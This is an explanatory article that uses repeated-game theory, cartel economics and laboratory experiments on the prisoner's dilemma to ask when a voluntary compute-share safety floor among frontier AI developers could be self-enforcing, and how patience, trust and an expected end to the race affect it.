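# Repeated-game conditions for a self-enforcing safety floor among AI developers

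## What a safety floor is and why developers are tempted to break it

A safety floor is a minimum level of safety effort that each developer in an agreement among AI developers commits to maintain. The developers here are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI systems and compete for the same customers, researchers and chips. Safety effort is work that makes those systems less likely to do harm, such as researching whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, testing models before release, and monitoring them in use. A developer commits a breach when it puts in less effort than the floor requires.

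A government could impose a floor by law, and most people who have proposed one want that. Without a law or another outside enforcer, the floor lasts only if each developer expects to lose more from its rivals' response to a breach than it gains from the breach. A floor that lasts for this reason is self-enforcing. Economists study such agreements with the theory of repeated games. They have long applied it to price cartels, and it can also show when a safety floor would hold.

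### Forms and proposed levels

Most recent proposals measure safety effort as a share of compute, the processing capacity of a developer's chips. A share of staff would be easier to count, but it means less as AI systems take over more of the research. A testing minimum requires a procedure instead, such as an agreed set of tests by outside evaluators before any release. A cap on the speed of capability development limits what a developer may do with the resources left after safety work.

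A lab can meet a safety floor without slowing its capability research, so developers who want to slow down also need a cap on speed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that puts 50% of its compute into capability research (training stronger models and testing better methods), 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. To meet a 25% floor, this lab must move another 20 percentage points of its compute into safety research. If all of that comes from serving customers, capability research keeps its 50% and every new capability arrives on its original date. If it all comes from capability research, that share falls to 30%. In Gan's scenario, the pace of research varies with the square root of the compute behind it, so the lab would then move at about 77% of its original speed (√(30/50) ≈ 0.77).

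The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, combined the two in August 2026. Its *How to pace the US frontier* includes a plan under which companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The group expects regulators to have great trouble telling safety research from capability research, since most projects mix them. It proposes publication as a remedy, so that a company that did capability work on its safety compute would fund that work alone but share the results with every competitor. Even so, the group would start the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It also offers a pure speed cap, under which developers could use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

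Two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), later proposed limiting capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose that developers publish audited accounts of their compute and then shift it out of capability research, which they define broadly as anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. In their hypothetical example, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, other research rises from 4% to 11%, and customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (the very rapid progress that might follow once AI systems do AI research) by about a year, but they doubt that this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

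ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post of 19 November on the forum LessWrong, asks for less but attaches a trigger. The ECI, or Epoch Capabilities Index, is a single score for how capable a model is. ptd puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 and, on the AI Futures Project's estimate, AI that outdoes top human experts at nearly everything at 210, so the commitment would bind shortly before that point and grow afterwards. The 25% is the midpoint of the 20 to 30% of capital costs that, by ptd's reading, nuclear plants often spend on safety. ptd calls it "obviously, not enough", and defends it as something companies might really agree to.

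The idea is older than the current debate. Gan recalls that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, and that Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In Gan's example lab, that third would come to less than ptd's quarter, because research of both kinds takes only 55% of compute, and a third of that is about 18% of the whole. None of these proposals bases its number on how much risk it would remove. Gan does try to estimate a reduction in risk. If full-speed development had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, extra safety research at customers' expense, concentrated early, would cut the chance to 51%. Gan takes the 75% assumption from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

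### Why developers say they cannot act alone

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that leaders of four rival AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. The first was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that capabilities had begun to outrun the work of controlling them, and that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". Anthropic promised on its own to give outside evaluators the access that employees have, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later encouraged similar steps across the industry. The next step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires the other companies to take part. Amodei added that some useful forms of this step are "legally challenging" and need government support.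 Berkowitz also quotes the essay's warning that if American companies slow by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects will pull ahead.

Two months later, in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also conceded a tension in Anthropic's strategy. A leading company has more power to pull others towards good practice, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

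In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, had made the same complaint in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), writing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down together. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said more bluntly in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

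In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), two Associated Press reporters observed that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump as obstacles. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said publicly that the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to address safety. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without the government, and said that a refusal would show that their campaign was a bid for rules that favour them.

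Some developers have made their restraint conditional. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a market-leading company that expects to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". A developer that prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race would make such a promise, but so would one that hopes its rivals will slow down while it does not. Because the promise alone can't show which kind of developer made it, it helps to look at the incentives.

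### A game with four payoffs

In this example, two labs, A and B, have agreed on a floor of 25% of compute. In each period, each lab keeps or breaches the floor without knowing the other's choice. One round of these choices and their payoffs is called the stage game. The table gives each lab's profit for the period, in arbitrary units.

| | B keeps the floor | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the floor** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 16 |
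| **A breaches** | A gets 16, B gets 2 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

Four letters stand for the payoffs from one lab's point of view.

C = 10 is the payoff when both labs keep the floor. They release models at about the same time, share the market and suffer few costly accidents.

T = 16 is the payoff from breaching alone. Suppose the labs meet the floor with resources taken from capability research, as in Gan's example, and A quietly moves its 20 points back. A now does research at about 1.3 times B's pace (√(50/30) ≈ 1.29). Its next model comes out first, and customers who would have gone to B go to A.

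S = 2 is what B gets in that case. It has paid for the safety work and lost the customers.

P = 6 is the payoff when both breach. Neither gains a lead, because the extra research on each side cancels out, while both suffer from more accidents, more cautious customers and hasty releases.

In a single round, if B keeps the floor, A gets 16 by breaching and 10 by keeping it. If B breaches, A gets 6 by breaching and 2 by keeping the floor. A therefore gets more by breaching whatever B does, and B has the same payoffs. Both breach and get 6 each, although they would have had 10 each under the agreement. Game theorists call a game with the order T > C > P > S a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the same name for the companies' situation. Taking turns to breach would also leave both labs worse off than the agreement, because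 each would alternate between 16 and 2 and average 9.

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these payoffs. The single-round result depends only on the order of the payoffs, but the conditions for keeping a floor over time also depend on how far apart they are.

The doubtful part of the order is C > P, the assumption that developers themselves do better when all keep the floor than when none does. Other models leave it out. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a two-company race, first published by Domingos and Han, in which each company earns 1.0 per round if both develop safely and 2.0 if neither does. If only one develops safely, it earns 0.6 and its unsafe rival earns 2.4. Unsafe development therefore earns a company more in any round, whatever its rival does, but at the end a company that has built up too much risk may lose everything it has earned. *Cooperating against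 Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also assumes that when two firms advance equally, both earn more. In that model, restraint can be worthwhile because a disaster would end both firms' profits for good. The table's value for P, 6, includes such losses in the payoff for the period, so it should be higher if developers would escape most of the losses from an accident. Once P exceeds 10, the developers have no common interest in a floor.

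*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives the assumption some support with a simulation of two rival countries. In one version, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race at full speed and 27% if both pause for 12 months and continue their safety research. If only the leader pauses for 12 months, the chance is almost as low, at 29%. But the leader cannot pause alone for longer without being overtaken, whereas a joint pause can continue, and after 36 months the risk falls to 2.3%. The rival's cooperation therefore helps mostly by allowing a longer pause. However, these figures measure risk to the world rather than profit, and a company bears only part of that risk.

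Amodei's second essay contains an argument against a different part of the order. Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers and so push rivals to copy them. Amodei says this works because recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice decided the matter, and those companies become more interested in it. In the table, this would add a bonus to a lab's payoff for keeping the floor. The bonus would have to exceed 4 for a lab to keep the floor when its rival breaches it, and 6 when its rival keeps it. Above 6, the labs would need no agreement. Amodei still regards the race to the bottom as "very real" and goes on to ask for legislation, which suggests that he does not expect the bonus to be large enough.

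### What repetition changes

AI developers decide how to use their compute month after month, against mostly the same rivals, and each can base its next decision on what the others have done. This can be modeled as a repeated game, in which the same players play a stage game again and again.

A strategy in such a game specifies what a lab will do in every period, given anything that could have happened before. Two examples are "always breach" and "keep the floor until the other lab breaches, then breach as well". The second makes no sense in a single round, where there is no earlier behaviour to respond to. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each lab, in which no lab could do better by changing only its own. In the single round, the only equilibrium is for both labs to breach.

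Suppose B follows the second plan and never returns to the floor after a breach. If A breaches, it gains 6 in that period (16 instead of 10). In every later period it gets 6 instead of 10, a loss of 4. If A cares about later profits as much as present ones, it has lost more than it gained after two periods of retaliation. If it cares much less about later profits, the breach may still pay. The condition on patience gives the exact threshold.

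A floor is self-enforcing if keeping it is part of an equilibrium of this kind. This requires that the labs can see a breach and would actually carry out the response they threaten, but it does not require goodwill or a contract. Repetition does not guarantee that the labs will keep the floor. If each lab expects the other to breach in every period, each does best to breach too, so the permanent race remains an equilibrium however long the game lasts.

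### The cartel as a model

A safety floor without an outside enforcer has the same structure as a price cartel. Firms in a cartel agree to keep their prices high, but each could win customers from the others by offering secret discounts, and a discount brings in more when the others keep faithfully to the agreed price. No court will enforce the agreement, because price-fixing is illegal. The cheated firms have to detect the discounts themselves, often only from a fall in their own sales, and they can punish the cheating by cutting their own prices. In a safety floor, safety effort corresponds to the high price, quietly moving compute into capability research corresponds to the secret discount, and a return to racing corresponds to the retaliatory price cuts. Cartels also have a long record of agreements that held or collapsed, which AI developers do not yet have.

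A safety floor is meant to protect people outside the agreement from accidents and misuse, so the public should want it to last, whereas a cartel profits at buyers' expense and the public is better off when it falls apart. Antitrust law does not distinguish the two so clearly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from cooperating on safety even when the benefits are demonstrable. But Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

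The suspicion is reasonable, because a floor can have some of the same effects as a cartel. If developers fund it from customers' compute, as in one of Gan's two cases, buyers get less service. If they add a cap on speed, they agree to release better products more slowly, and newcomers may find it harder to catch up if the rules bind them as well. Whether an agreement is a floor or a cartel in disguise therefore depends on how much harm it prevents and who bears the burden. The table above shows neither, because T, C, P and S measure only the developers' own gains and losses. A harmful agreement with the right payoffs can last for decades. Even a floor of great value to the public will fail if the developers would earn more in an open race, since a return to racing would then be no punishment.

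## How patience makes a floor self-enforcing

Breaching the floor raises a lab's profits now and lowers them later, so the lab's decision depends on how much it values later profits. Economists measure this with the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of payoff next period. A lab with δ = 0.9 treats 10 units next period as worth 9 now, and 10 units the period after that as worth 8.1. As δ rises from 0 to 1, a lab goes from caring only about the present to valuing future payoffs as much as present ones. The discount factor can reflect both the interest a lab could earn on money received earlier and the chance that the game ends before the later payoff arrives.

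### The patience needed to keep a floor

Suppose labs A and B both play grim trigger, a strategy in which each keeps the floor until either lab breaches, then breaches in every later period. In the example, a lab earns C = 10 per period while both keep the floor, T = 16 in a period when it breaches alone, and P = 6 per period when both breach.

If A keeps the floor, it gets C in every period. The value of that today is

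C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

(To see why, call the sum V. Everything after the first term equals δ times V, so V = C + δV.)

If A breaches, it gets T once and P ever after, which is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

A has no reason to breach if keeping the floor is worth at least as much as breaching. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ turns this into C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

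δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

In the example the threshold is 6/10, or 0.6. At that level of patience, keeping the floor and breaching it are each worth 25. At δ = 0.5 breaching is worth more (22 against 20), and at δ = 0.8 keeping the floor is worth more (50 against 40).

If A gains nothing by breaching now, it also gains nothing by planning to breach later, because it faces the same comparison after any number of periods without a breach. B is also willing to carry out its threat, because once the floor has collapsed, each lab expects the other to breach in every later period, and a lab that returned to the floor alone would get 2 instead of 6. Neither lab therefore gains by departing from the strategy before or after a breach, so the labs' strategies form what game theorists call a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

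The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a secret lead earned a lab 13 instead of 16, the threshold would fall to 3/7, or about 0.43. If an open race yielded 9 instead of 6, it would rise to 6/7, or about 0.86. As P approaches C, the threshold approaches 1, because a lab that would lose almost nothing in a race has almost no reason to avoid one. S, the payoff from keeping the floor alone, does not appear in the formula because a lab that is certain its rival follows grim trigger never expects to receive it.

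A threshold of 0.6 is fairly low by ordinary business standards. If a period is a year and developers discount only for interest, even a 20% rate gives a δ of about 0.83. The more serious threats to patience are that the race might end or that its largest prizes might be close.

### What the folk theorems prove

The argument also works with more than two labs and more than two options, as Friedman (1971) showed in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* ("supergame" is another word for a repeated game). If some outcome of a stage game gives every player more than one of its single-round equilibria does, the players can sustain that outcome in the infinitely repeated game, provided that they discount the future little enough. After any departure, they revert to the single-round equilibrium for good. Friedman dealt explicitly only with the weaker kind of equilibrium, in which nobody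 gains by departing from the plan at the outset. The strategies also meet the stricter standard of subgame perfection, because playing a single-round equilibrium forever is itself an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that players can often sustain a much wider range of outcomes. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. With two players, any feasible pair of average payoffs above these minimums can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. In their proof, if either player departs from the plan, each plays the strategy that most limits the other's payoff for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to the plan. If either departs during the punishment, it starts again.

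With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin need another assumption, which they call full dimensionality. Roughly, it must be possible to raise one player's payoff without also raising everyone else's. The group can then reward players who lowered their own payoffs to punish a culprit, without rewarding the culprit too. Their counterexample is a game in which three players always receive identical payoffs. However patient the players are, no equilibrium gives them an average payoff below 1/4, although the general result would suggest that lower averages are possible. AI developers' payoffs are not tied together so closely, so this obstacle probably matters little for a safety floor.

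Friedman's result fully covers the two-lab example. The worst B can do to A is breach, and A then gets 6 by breaching too, the same payoff as in an open race. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem adds to Friedman's result only where rivals can hurt a breacher more than they would by racing.

Economists call these results folk theorems because the original version circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. The versions above assume that the same game repeats with no last period known in advance, and that every player sees exactly what the others have done. Fudenberg and Maskin also prove a version for long games with a known end, in which each player allows for a small chance that a rival is irrational. The versions for endless games give no generally useful threshold for patience, because "close enough to 1" depends on the game. For a safety floor, the formula with T, C and P is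 more informative than the theorem behind it.

### Why the race remains an equilibrium

A folk theorem proves that an equilibrium with the floor exists, but racing forever is also an equilibrium, whether δ is 0.1 or 0.99. Patient labs could also settle on something in between, such as keeping the floor in odd-numbered months and racing in even-numbered ones, for an average payoff of 8 each.

The labs could even take turns breaching the floor, which in the example requires less patience than keeping it. The lab whose turn it is to keep the floor gets 2 now and 16 next period, and the pattern then repeats. If it refuses and the arrangement collapses, it gets 6 in every period. Over each pair of periods, it is therefore willing to take its turn if 2 + 16δ ≥ 6 + 6δ, or δ ≥ 0.4. If δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the labs could sustain this rotation but not a floor that both keep.

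In Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium below δ = 1/2 is for both players to defect (the equivalent of a breach) in every period. At 1/2, many others appear at once, including permanent cooperation backed by grim trigger. More patience gives the players more equilibria to choose from but doesn't determine which one they choose.

*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) also objects that predictions from these models usually depend on common knowledge of the exact discount factor, meaning that each player must know it, know that the others know it, and so on. Suppose that A and B both have a δ of 0.8, well above the threshold, but A believes that B's is 0.5. A lab that impatient would breach, so A expects to be left keeping the floor alone and breaches first, even though both labs are patient enough to sustain it. Investors' demands, cash reserves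 and private forecasts of AI progress all affect a developer's patience, and rivals can only guess at most of them.

### How high a floor patience can hold

In the example so far, the labs either keep the 25% floor or race. Developers who can't sustain a demanding floor could agree on a lower one, and a slightly richer model shows how much that helps.

Let s stand for a lab's safety effort, in units chosen so that a lab left to itself would pick s = 1. If lab i chooses s_i and its rival chooses s_j, lab i's payoff for the period is

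s_i + s_j − s_i²/2.

The first term is the benefit a lab gets from its own effort, through fewer accidents and more customer trust. The second is the benefit it gets from its rival's effort, since an accident at either lab would alarm the customers and regulators of both. The last term is the cost, which rises faster and faster as safety work draws resources away from more valuable uses.

An extra unit of effort adds 1 to a lab's own payoff and subtracts s_i, so a lab that considers only its own payoff stops at s = 1, whatever its rival does. The same unit also adds 1 to the rival's payoff. If the labs maximised their combined payoff, they would count a benefit of 2 for each unit and stop at s = 2. The floors worth agreeing on therefore lie between 1 and 2, and "racing" now means that both labs fall back to 1, not that they abandon safety altogether.

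If both keep a floor of s, each gets C = 2s − s²/2. A lab that breaches does best by dropping straight to 1, which earns it T = s + 1/2 while its rival still keeps the floor. After the collapse both choose 1 and get P = 3/2. Subtracting gives

T − C = (s − 1)²/2 and T − P = s − 1.

The grim-trigger condition then becomes δ ≥ (s − 1)/2, so the highest floor that labs with discount factor δ can sustain is 1 + 2δ, until it reaches the joint best of 2 at δ = 0.5.

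| Discount factor δ | Highest sustainable floor | One-off gain from a breach | Loss per period after collapse | Share of the possible joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |

Even very impatient labs can sustain some floor above 1. A lab's gain from one breach, (s − 1)²/2, grows with the square of the floor's distance from 1, the level a lab would choose alone. Its loss from a collapse is (s − 1)(3 − s)/2 per period, which grows roughly in proportion to that distance when s is close to 1. At a floor of 1.02, each period of collapse loses a lab 99 times what it could gain from one breach. A lab at its own best level gives up almost nothing by doing slightly more, because the benefit of the next unit nearly equals its cost, but it gets the full benefit of its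 rival's extra effort without bearing the cost.

Labs with a δ of 0.25 will end up at 1 if they insist on a floor of 2. They can sustain a floor of 1.5, which still gives them three quarters of the joint gain. The AI Futures Project proposed its low starting minimum of about 5% for a different reason, but that minimum would also keep the early temptation to defect small.

A floor of 2 is jointly best for the labs, but their payoffs leave out most of the harm that an accident would do to everyone else. The public might well want a floor of 2.5. The threat of collapse can sustain that floor, or any other below 3, if the labs are patient enough. But both labs would be better off with 2, so somebody else would have to persuade them to go higher.

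The result that modest floors need less patience also depends on smooth competition, in which a slightly faster lab wins slightly more business. If the smallest lead instead captured the whole market and an open race left no profit for anyone, a breach would double a lab's profit however low the floor was. Then T = 2C and P = 0, so the patience threshold would be 1/2 at every floor height, and lowering the floor would not help labs less patient than that. How closely AI development resembles this case is an empirical question, but labs have behaved as though being first is worth a great deal.

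Trade policy offers a parallel in which the level of cooperation changes with circumstances. Bagwell and Staiger (1988), in *A Theory of Managed Trade*, model two countries that would both gain from free trade. Either could profit for a while by surprising the other with a tariff, which shifts prices in its own favour, but the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs restrains them. The volume of trade varies from period to period, and a surprise tariff brings in more when the volume is high. The countries can sustain free trade up to a critical volume. Above it, they do best to raise the agreed tariff just enough to remove the temptation, so that cooperation continues at a lower level.

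The same reasoning would apply to labs when a breach was unusually profitable, for instance because both were close to a major advance. If labs with δ = 0.5 and a floor of 2 could gain four times as much as usual from a breach in one period, the future loss that deters them would still be worth only 0.5 today. A floor of 2 would fail in that period, but a floor of 1.5 would hold, and the labs could return to 2 afterwards. An agreement with such an escape clause would last longer than a rigid one. Unfortunately, the periods just before a major advance may also be when safety work matters most.

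### What players do when the condition holds

In laboratory experiments, economists have pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for money and let chance decide after each round whether the game continues. If the probability of another round is 3/4, a point in the next round is worth three quarters of a point now, so the continuation probability serves as the discount factor δ. Economists can therefore observe the discount factor and run the game several times under different conditions, which nobody can do with the race among AI developers.

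In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) ran such an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They played anonymously through computers and met each partner in only one game. In half of the sessions, a public roll of a four-sided die decided whether the game continued. Once players had some practice, they cooperated in about 9% of choices when the game had only one round, 27% when the continuation probability was 1/2, and 37% when it was 3/4.

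Longer games might encourage cooperation for reasons unrelated to any threat, so Dal Bó used the other sessions as a control. Students in those sessions knew the game would last exactly one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths in the sessions with the die. In the first round of four-round games, 35% cooperated, compared with 46% in the matching games of uncertain length. By the fourth round, when players in the fixed-length games knew that no retaliation could follow, the figures were 11% and 35%.

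Dal Bó also tested the threshold, using two sets of payoffs that differed only slightly. The threshold, (T − C)/(T − P), is 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second, so at a continuation probability of 1/2 mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and in 19% with the second. The condition evidently mattered, but mutual cooperation was uncommon even when it held.

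The students may have needed more practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave 266 students at New York University much more. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new randomly chosen partner for each game. A lone defector earned 50 points, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. The payoff for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the continuation probability was 1/2 or 3/4, which makes six versions of the game. The table gives the share of players who cooperated in the first round, across all the games they played.

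| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium | Cooperation at δ = 1/2 | Cooperation at δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 39% | 85% |

In the one version where cooperation was not an equilibrium (a payoff of 32 and δ = 1/2), the students learned to defect with practice. Early in the sessions, 29% cooperated in the first round of a game, but after more than 110 rounds of play only 5.5% did. In the five versions where cooperation was an equilibrium, the average rose with practice from 39% to only 50%, and cooperation fell in some groups. With a payoff of 40 and δ = 1/2, the students had more patience than the formula requires, yet fewer than one in five cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation being an equilibrium is necessary for experienced players to cooperate, but far from sufficient.

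*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combines data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 32 versions of the game. By the seventh repeated game, 49% of players cooperated in the first round where cooperation was an equilibrium, and 14% where it was not. About two thirds of the choices come from papers that Dal Bó, Fréchette or both wrote, but they report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

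In each subject's first game, the figures were 51% and 34%, so beginners responded much less to the condition than practised players did. AI developers resemble the beginners in that they will play this game once, with no practice rounds. But they also have far more at stake than students who earn about $20, and far more time to think, which might bring them closer to the theory. The experiments can't show which of these matters more.

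### The risk of cooperating first

The threshold formula assumes that a player is sure the other will follow grim trigger. Real players are not sure, and one who cooperates while the other defects gets S for that round. The survey therefore examines how confident a player must be before cooperation becomes the better choice.

Let p be the probability that the other lab follows grim trigger, and suppose that otherwise it always breaches. If the rival turns out to be a cooperator, a lab that also follows grim trigger avoids the collapse, which is worth δ(C − P)/(1 − δ) today, and forgoes the one-off gain of T − C. If the rival always breaches, the lab loses P − S in the first period and nothing afterwards, since it then breaches too. Keeping the floor is the better choice if p is at least

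(P − S) / [(P − S) + δ(C − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − C)].

In the example, a lab at the threshold of δ = 0.6 will cooperate only if it is certain that its rival will too. The probability it must assign to its rival cooperating falls to 55% at δ = 0.7, 29% at 0.8 and 12% at 0.9. Economists call cooperation risk dominant when a belief of 50% is enough. This happens once δ reaches (T − C + P − S)/(T − S), which is about 0.71 in the example, higher than the 0.6 at which the floor becomes an equilibrium.

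This measure explains much of what the threshold alone cannot. In the 2011 experiment, students with a payoff of 40 needed to be 72% confident in their partners when δ was 1/2, but only 27% confident when δ was 3/4. With practice, first-round cooperation fell from 31% to 22% across the versions where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and rose from 47% to 71% across those where it was both. Previous partners also mattered. In the survey data, players were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their last partner had done so.

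Even risk dominance does not guarantee cooperation. The survey compares two versions of the game with δ = 0.875, and cooperation is risk dominant in both. In the first, a player who cooperates alone loses a third of what mutual cooperation would have added, and 86% of players cooperated. In the second, that player loses three and a half times what mutual cooperation would have added, and only about a third of players cooperated. The temptation to defect was also somewhat greater in the second version, but the main difference was the larger loss from cooperating alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high rates of cooperation only where conditions are so favourable that even a rather suspicious player does well to cooperate.

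If doubt about the other side is the obstacle, communication should help. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) first raised the number of players from two to four in a game where cooperation succeeds only if everyone joins in. The equilibrium condition stayed the same, but each player now had to trust three others, and first-round cooperation fell from 50% to 3.5%. They then let players exchange free-form messages before the game, in a version where fewer than 1% had cooperated at first. With messages, 95% cooperated in the first round and 80% in later rounds. But when they lowered the continuation probability until cooperation was barely an equilibrium, communication no longer helped.

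*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes an experiment on AI agents that takes the same lesson into account. The prompt describes one cooperative plan, in which an agent cooperates, retaliates for three rounds if exploited, and then forgives. Because the prompt removes much of the doubt about the other player, the paper treats success as evidence only of what agents do when they already hold favourable beliefs. A published safety agreement that specified the response to a breach could give developers a similar shared expectation. The public statements by rival chief executives in September 2026 may have created a little of this expectation, although none of them specified what a company would do if another defected.

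Labs can also reduce the risk by choosing a lower floor. In the model with a variable floor, a lab that keeps s while its rival stays at 1 loses (s − 1)²/2 compared with racing, so lowering the floor shrinks this loss as fast as it shrinks the temptation. With δ = 0.5, the labs can in principle sustain the joint best of 2, but only if each is certain the other will keep it. At a floor of 1.5, each needs to be only one-third confident, and they still get three quarters of the joint gain. The highest floor that passes the 50% test is (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), or about 1.67. Labs that distrust each other therefore have good reason to start below the highest floor their patience could support and raise it as trust grows, although a rival that has kept a low floor may still breach a higher one.

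## What happens to patience when the race may end

AI developers are usually less sure than firms in a price cartel that they will still be competing next year. One developer might build systems that put it permanently ahead, or a government might take over the most advanced work or halt it. Once the competition ends, rivals can no longer retaliate for an earlier breach. A developer that expects an early end therefore has less reason to keep to the safety floor, even if it can borrow at a low interest rate.

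### The parts of the effective discount rate

The effective discount rate, ρ, combines three yearly rates:

ρ = r + h − γ.

The cost of capital, r, is the return that investors demand. The chance that the competition ends, because somebody wins it or something stops it, is h. The stakes, meaning all four payoffs in the example, grow at rate γ. Suppose a lab earns 10 this year. If the competition continues, it will earn 10e^γ next year. The competition continues with probability e^(−h), and a unit of money next year is worth e^(−r) today. Multiplying the three gives 10e^(−ρ), where ρ = r + h − γ, so for a one-year period δ = e^(−ρ).

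The table compares some values with the threshold of 0.6 from the example.

| r | h | γ | δ | Does the floor hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.55 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.58 | No |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.61 | Yes |

Because h is a continuous rate, h = 0.35 means a 30% chance that the competition ends within a year, and an average of almost three years until it ends. With r = 0.10 and constant stakes, the floor holds if h is at most about 0.41, which corresponds to an average of about two and a half years.

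Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, adjust the discount factor in the same way. In their basic case, two firms sell identical products and a price war leaves neither with any profit, so they can keep prices high if δ is at least 0.5. If there is a 30% chance each period that an outsider's innovation drives both firms out of the market, the required δ rises to 0.71. They conclude that antitrust authorities have less reason to worry about collusion in markets where innovation is rapid. The same effect makes a safety floor harder to sustain.

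An expected end to the competition weakens the voluntary floor, even when that end is good for safety. Suppose the labs expect a law to make the floor compulsory in two years. After that, each lab will get C whatever it did before, so the coming law removes part of the punishment that deters labs from breaching the floor in the meantime. Legislators could offset this by promising stricter treatment for any lab that breaches the floor before the law takes effect.

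A disaster could also end the competition for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a breach can make a disaster more likely, and h alone does not capture how this changes the comparison.

### A last round that everyone can see coming

The formula treats h as constant, so each year looks like the one before. If the labs instead know exactly when the competition will end, no amount of patience is enough to sustain the floor in the standard theory. If the competition will last three more years, a breach in the third year can't be punished afterward, so both labs breach. In the second year, they know they will both breach in the third whatever happens, so they have nothing to lose by breaching then too. The same reasoning applies to the first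 year. Game theorists call this backward induction.

An uncertain end avoids the problem if every year might be followed by another. It does not help if all the labs know that the competition cannot outlast, say, 2030, because they can reason backwards from that year even if the competition may well end sooner. But this reasoning works only if the limit is common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

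A predictable fall in patience can start the same reasoning. Suppose labs with r = 0.10 and constant stakes expect h to be 0.20 until 2028 and 0.50 from then on. Their δ is 0.74 now, well above the threshold. But they know the floor will fail in 2028, so in 2027 they have no future cooperation to protect, and the floor unravels year by year back to the present. If they expected h to fall again after a dangerous period, the hope of resuming cooperation could restore some of the threat.

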